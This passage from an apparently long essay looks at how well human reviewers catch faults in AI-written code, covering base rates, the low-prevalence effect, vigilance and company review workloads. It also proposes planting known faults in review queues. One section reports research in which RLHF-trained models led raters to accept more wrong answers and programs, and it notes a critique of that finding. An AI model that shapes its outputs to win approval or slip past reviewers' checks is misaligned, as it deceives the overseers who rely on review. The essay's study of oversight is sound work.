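In the table below, the reviewers are equally good in every row, with a d′ of about 1.4, and only the number of faulty changes differs.

| Faulty changes, of 200 | Caught | Missed | Correct changes rejected | Justified share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 5 | 89% |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 47% |
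| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 14% |

False alarms therefore matter much more at work than in the laboratory. Compared with a short description, Hossain and colleagues' ledger raised the hit rate from 45% to 76% and the false alarm rate from 8.3% to 14.2%, which is worthwhile when half the requests are unsafe. If only four in 200 were unsafe, reviewers using the ledger would catch about 1.2 more of them and wrongly reject 11 or 12 more safe requests.

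Reviewers who want to be right as often as possible also have a reason to be more lenient when errors are rare. With the same d′, reviewers who rejected only 1% of correct changes would catch about 17% of faulty ones. They would miss about 3.3 of the 4 faulty changes each week, but 97% of their verdicts would be right, up from 94%.

### Rare targets in visual search

The table uses the same hit rate however rare errors are, but in visual search, where people look for a particular item in a picture, the hit rate falls as targets become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with baggage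 scans, mammograms and road hazards.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners. They list three possible causes: when targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before calling something a target, or look less often at items that resemble one.

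People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and many remedies for this effect have failed, including some that resemble proposals for code review. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, nor did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated it, but they then picked an item in every picture, even when there was no target. When other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. A tool that asks a reviewer to name the riskiest line and then decide whether to reject the change could have the same problem.

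Attention can also fade during a long session, an effect psychologists call a decline in vigilance. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Fading attention may also help explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

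### Planting known targets

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find rare targets. The researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people after each of these trials whether they had been right. People then caught more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials but also raised more false alarms.

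Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students looking for a letter T among L shapes. The ordinary task had 250 pictures, 25 of them with a T. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures, each with a T and followed by feedback. Students caught more of the ordinary targets with the extra pictures than without them, and false alarms stayed at around 1% to 2%. The students had therefore probably become more sensitive, though with so few false alarms, a small change in how readily they reported a T would be hard to detect.

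Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Its main purpose is to train screeners and monitor their performance, much as Hutchison and colleagues used planted suggestions to measure students' attention.

However, when 160 students in a second experiment had to find either a T or an O, planting only one of the letters did not make them better at finding the other. Eye tracking of another 32 students may explain why. With planted targets, the share of cases in which students never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they looked at no more items before giving up. Planting targets had apparently changed where they looked. A team that planted only wrong comparison signs might therefore teach its reviewers to check comparison signs without helping them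 notice a missing refund rule.

Becker and colleagues also added enough pictures with targets to raise the share containing one from 10% to 25%. A final experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback. To reach 25%, the team with four faulty changes among 200 would have to plant about 61 more every week. These experiments don't show how few planted errors would be enough.

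### Whether reviewers of AI output show these effects

Nobody appears to have tested how rare errors or fading attention affect the review of AI output by varying how often the output is wrong or how long people review it. The closest evidence on rare errors comes from Dechand and colleagues' pilot tests with key fingerprints, in which people caught more attacks when attacks were frequent. The closest evidence on fading attention is the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, which may have had another cause.

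Code review also differs from visual search. A reviewer doesn't know what the error will look like, takes minutes rather than seconds, and can run a test. Reviewers also read code to learn how it works, so they may keep reading after they have stopped expecting an error. These differences could weaken the effect, but an interface designer can't assume it is absent.

Yu and colleagues used GitHub records to follow reviewers over months, dividing each person's reviews of agent-written code into ten stages. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which is evidence against the explanation that agents simply improved. The typical size of a pull request did not change.

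Reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of less careful inspection. But the drop may partly reflect the approvals themselves, because reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in a queue. These findings can't replace a measure of the code's quality, which the study lacks.

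### What companies do when the workload grows

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

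The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published shares and the growth in volume.

| Review by a person | For every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
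| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work still did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out hidden problems or ones that develop more slowly. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

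The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a different response in data from hundreds of companies. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) describes the October version of their paper. After companies adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but did not finish significantly more features. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. The average time from submission to merging rose by 49%, from about 7 days to 10.5, according to Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026).

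A November update changes one of these results. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the update covers 655 companies through August 2026. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, though the economists call the increase in completed tasks borderline. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

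Woodruff, a software developer, had written days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without proper review. The update led Woodruff to withdraw that claim and argue that reviewers are catching the additional faults. That may be right, but reviewers who had become stricter, and no better at telling faulty code from sound code, would also take longer and send more changes back. Neither figure shows how many of their objections were justified.

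The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. At He and colleagues' company, an AI-written change took about 20% longer to review than a comparable change and drew about 9% more human comments, even as more of the company's work bypassed human reviewers. Most of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data may not have shifted as much work away from human reviewers, since AI agents acted as reviewers on only 10.8% of pull requests in the October version.

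Public AI projects show a smaller gap in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

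Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the extra code never becomes finished software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports increases of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The researchers attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, but the comparison doesn't show how well people do it.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The publisher LeadDev ran the survey, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from that answer. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users. Most of the others would have no direct way to tell if their reviewers had started to miss more.

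### What reverts and incidents leave out

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. It happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than correcting it. Probably nobody would notice the online shop's wrong delivery charge. If the owner did, the easiest fix would be to add the missing equals sign, which would count as a new change and not a revert.

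Incident counts are unlikely to include a subtle error, because companies usually record an incident only when a service fails or someone gains unauthorized access. Bug reports could include the error if a customer complained. But as a team gets busier, it may have less time to investigate complaints, so the number of reported bugs can stay flat while actual bugs increase.

A large fall in reviewers' performance might therefore barely affect the share of changes that programmers revert. Suppose heavier workloads cut the hit rate in the 200-change example from 40% to 20%. The share of approved changes that are faulty would rise from about 1.3% to 1.7%. If programmers reverted one in ten of those faulty changes, the share reverted would rise from 0.13% to 0.17%. Researchers would need about 130,000 approved changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The study by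 He and colleagues covered 196,212 pull requests in total, including those that the company never merged.

Averages can also hide differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in popular public projects. The odds of a later revert were half the baseline odds for the best agent and 1.31 times the baseline odds for the worst. People may have given each agent different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the agents' ability. But if a company switched some of its work to a better agent while its reviewers became less careful, its overall revert rate could stay the same.

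### Outputs trained to win approval

The errors reviewers meet at work may also be harder to spot than the ones researchers plant. Many AI companies train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI built CriticGPT because this training can reward errors that the raters miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using automatic scores based on different sets of human ratings. They had no suitable ratings for the programming model, so they rewarded programs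 that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work even though it had become barely more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but the faulty programs often passed those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic.

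Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They call their own evidence partial because they did not redo everything, but think the bugs are enough to cast doubt on the conclusions. They don't dispute the general argument that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

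The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor basis for predicting how today's models affect reviewers. Regardless of those figures, if a company trains or selects a coding agent by whether its work passes certain checks, the remaining faults will tend to be ones those checks miss. An interface that shows reviewers the same checks will add little, even if it worked well in an experiment where researchers chose the faults by hand.

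### Testing reviewers in their daily work

Researchers could test whether a laboratory gain lasts by planting known faults in real review queues for several months. They would randomly assign each change to the old or new interface, and software would stop any planted fault from being merged. The faults should come from the teams' own past mistakes, including those made by the agents they now use. To measure false alarms, experts would also have to check a sample of the real changes that reviewers rejected.

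Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60% would take nearly 100 verdicts on planted faults with each interface. If ten teams each received two planted faults a week, they would produce enough verdicts to compare two interfaces in about ten weeks. The study would need to run longer than that, because verdicts by the same reviewer tend to be alike and because a gain might fade after the first few weeks. Giving some teams more planted faults than others would also test for the low-prevalence effect.

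The planted faults could change how people review. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would get better at finding the planted kinds, which would make review look more reliable than it is. To check for this, researchers could hold back some kinds of fault until the final weeks and compare how often reviewers find the new and familiar kinds. Planting fewer faults would affect reviewers less, but the study would take longer.

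Reviewers would have to agree in advance to receive planted faults without knowing which changes contained them. They should also know who will see their individual results. US airport screeners must take more training if they fall below a set standard at spotting fake weapons projected into X-ray images, and a programmer who feared a similar consequence might reject anything doubtful. Getting consent would be harder in a public project, where anyone may review a change.

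Each planted fault also takes review time, which is already scarce at the companies Chen and Stratton studied. Another programmer might copy the faulty code before the researchers remove it, and a failure in the blocking software could release it to customers. A company might accept that risk for a fault in a delivery charge but not for a fault in a rule about who can approve payments. Researchers could test the payment rule on a copy of the program, but the reviewers would know that no real money depended on their verdict.
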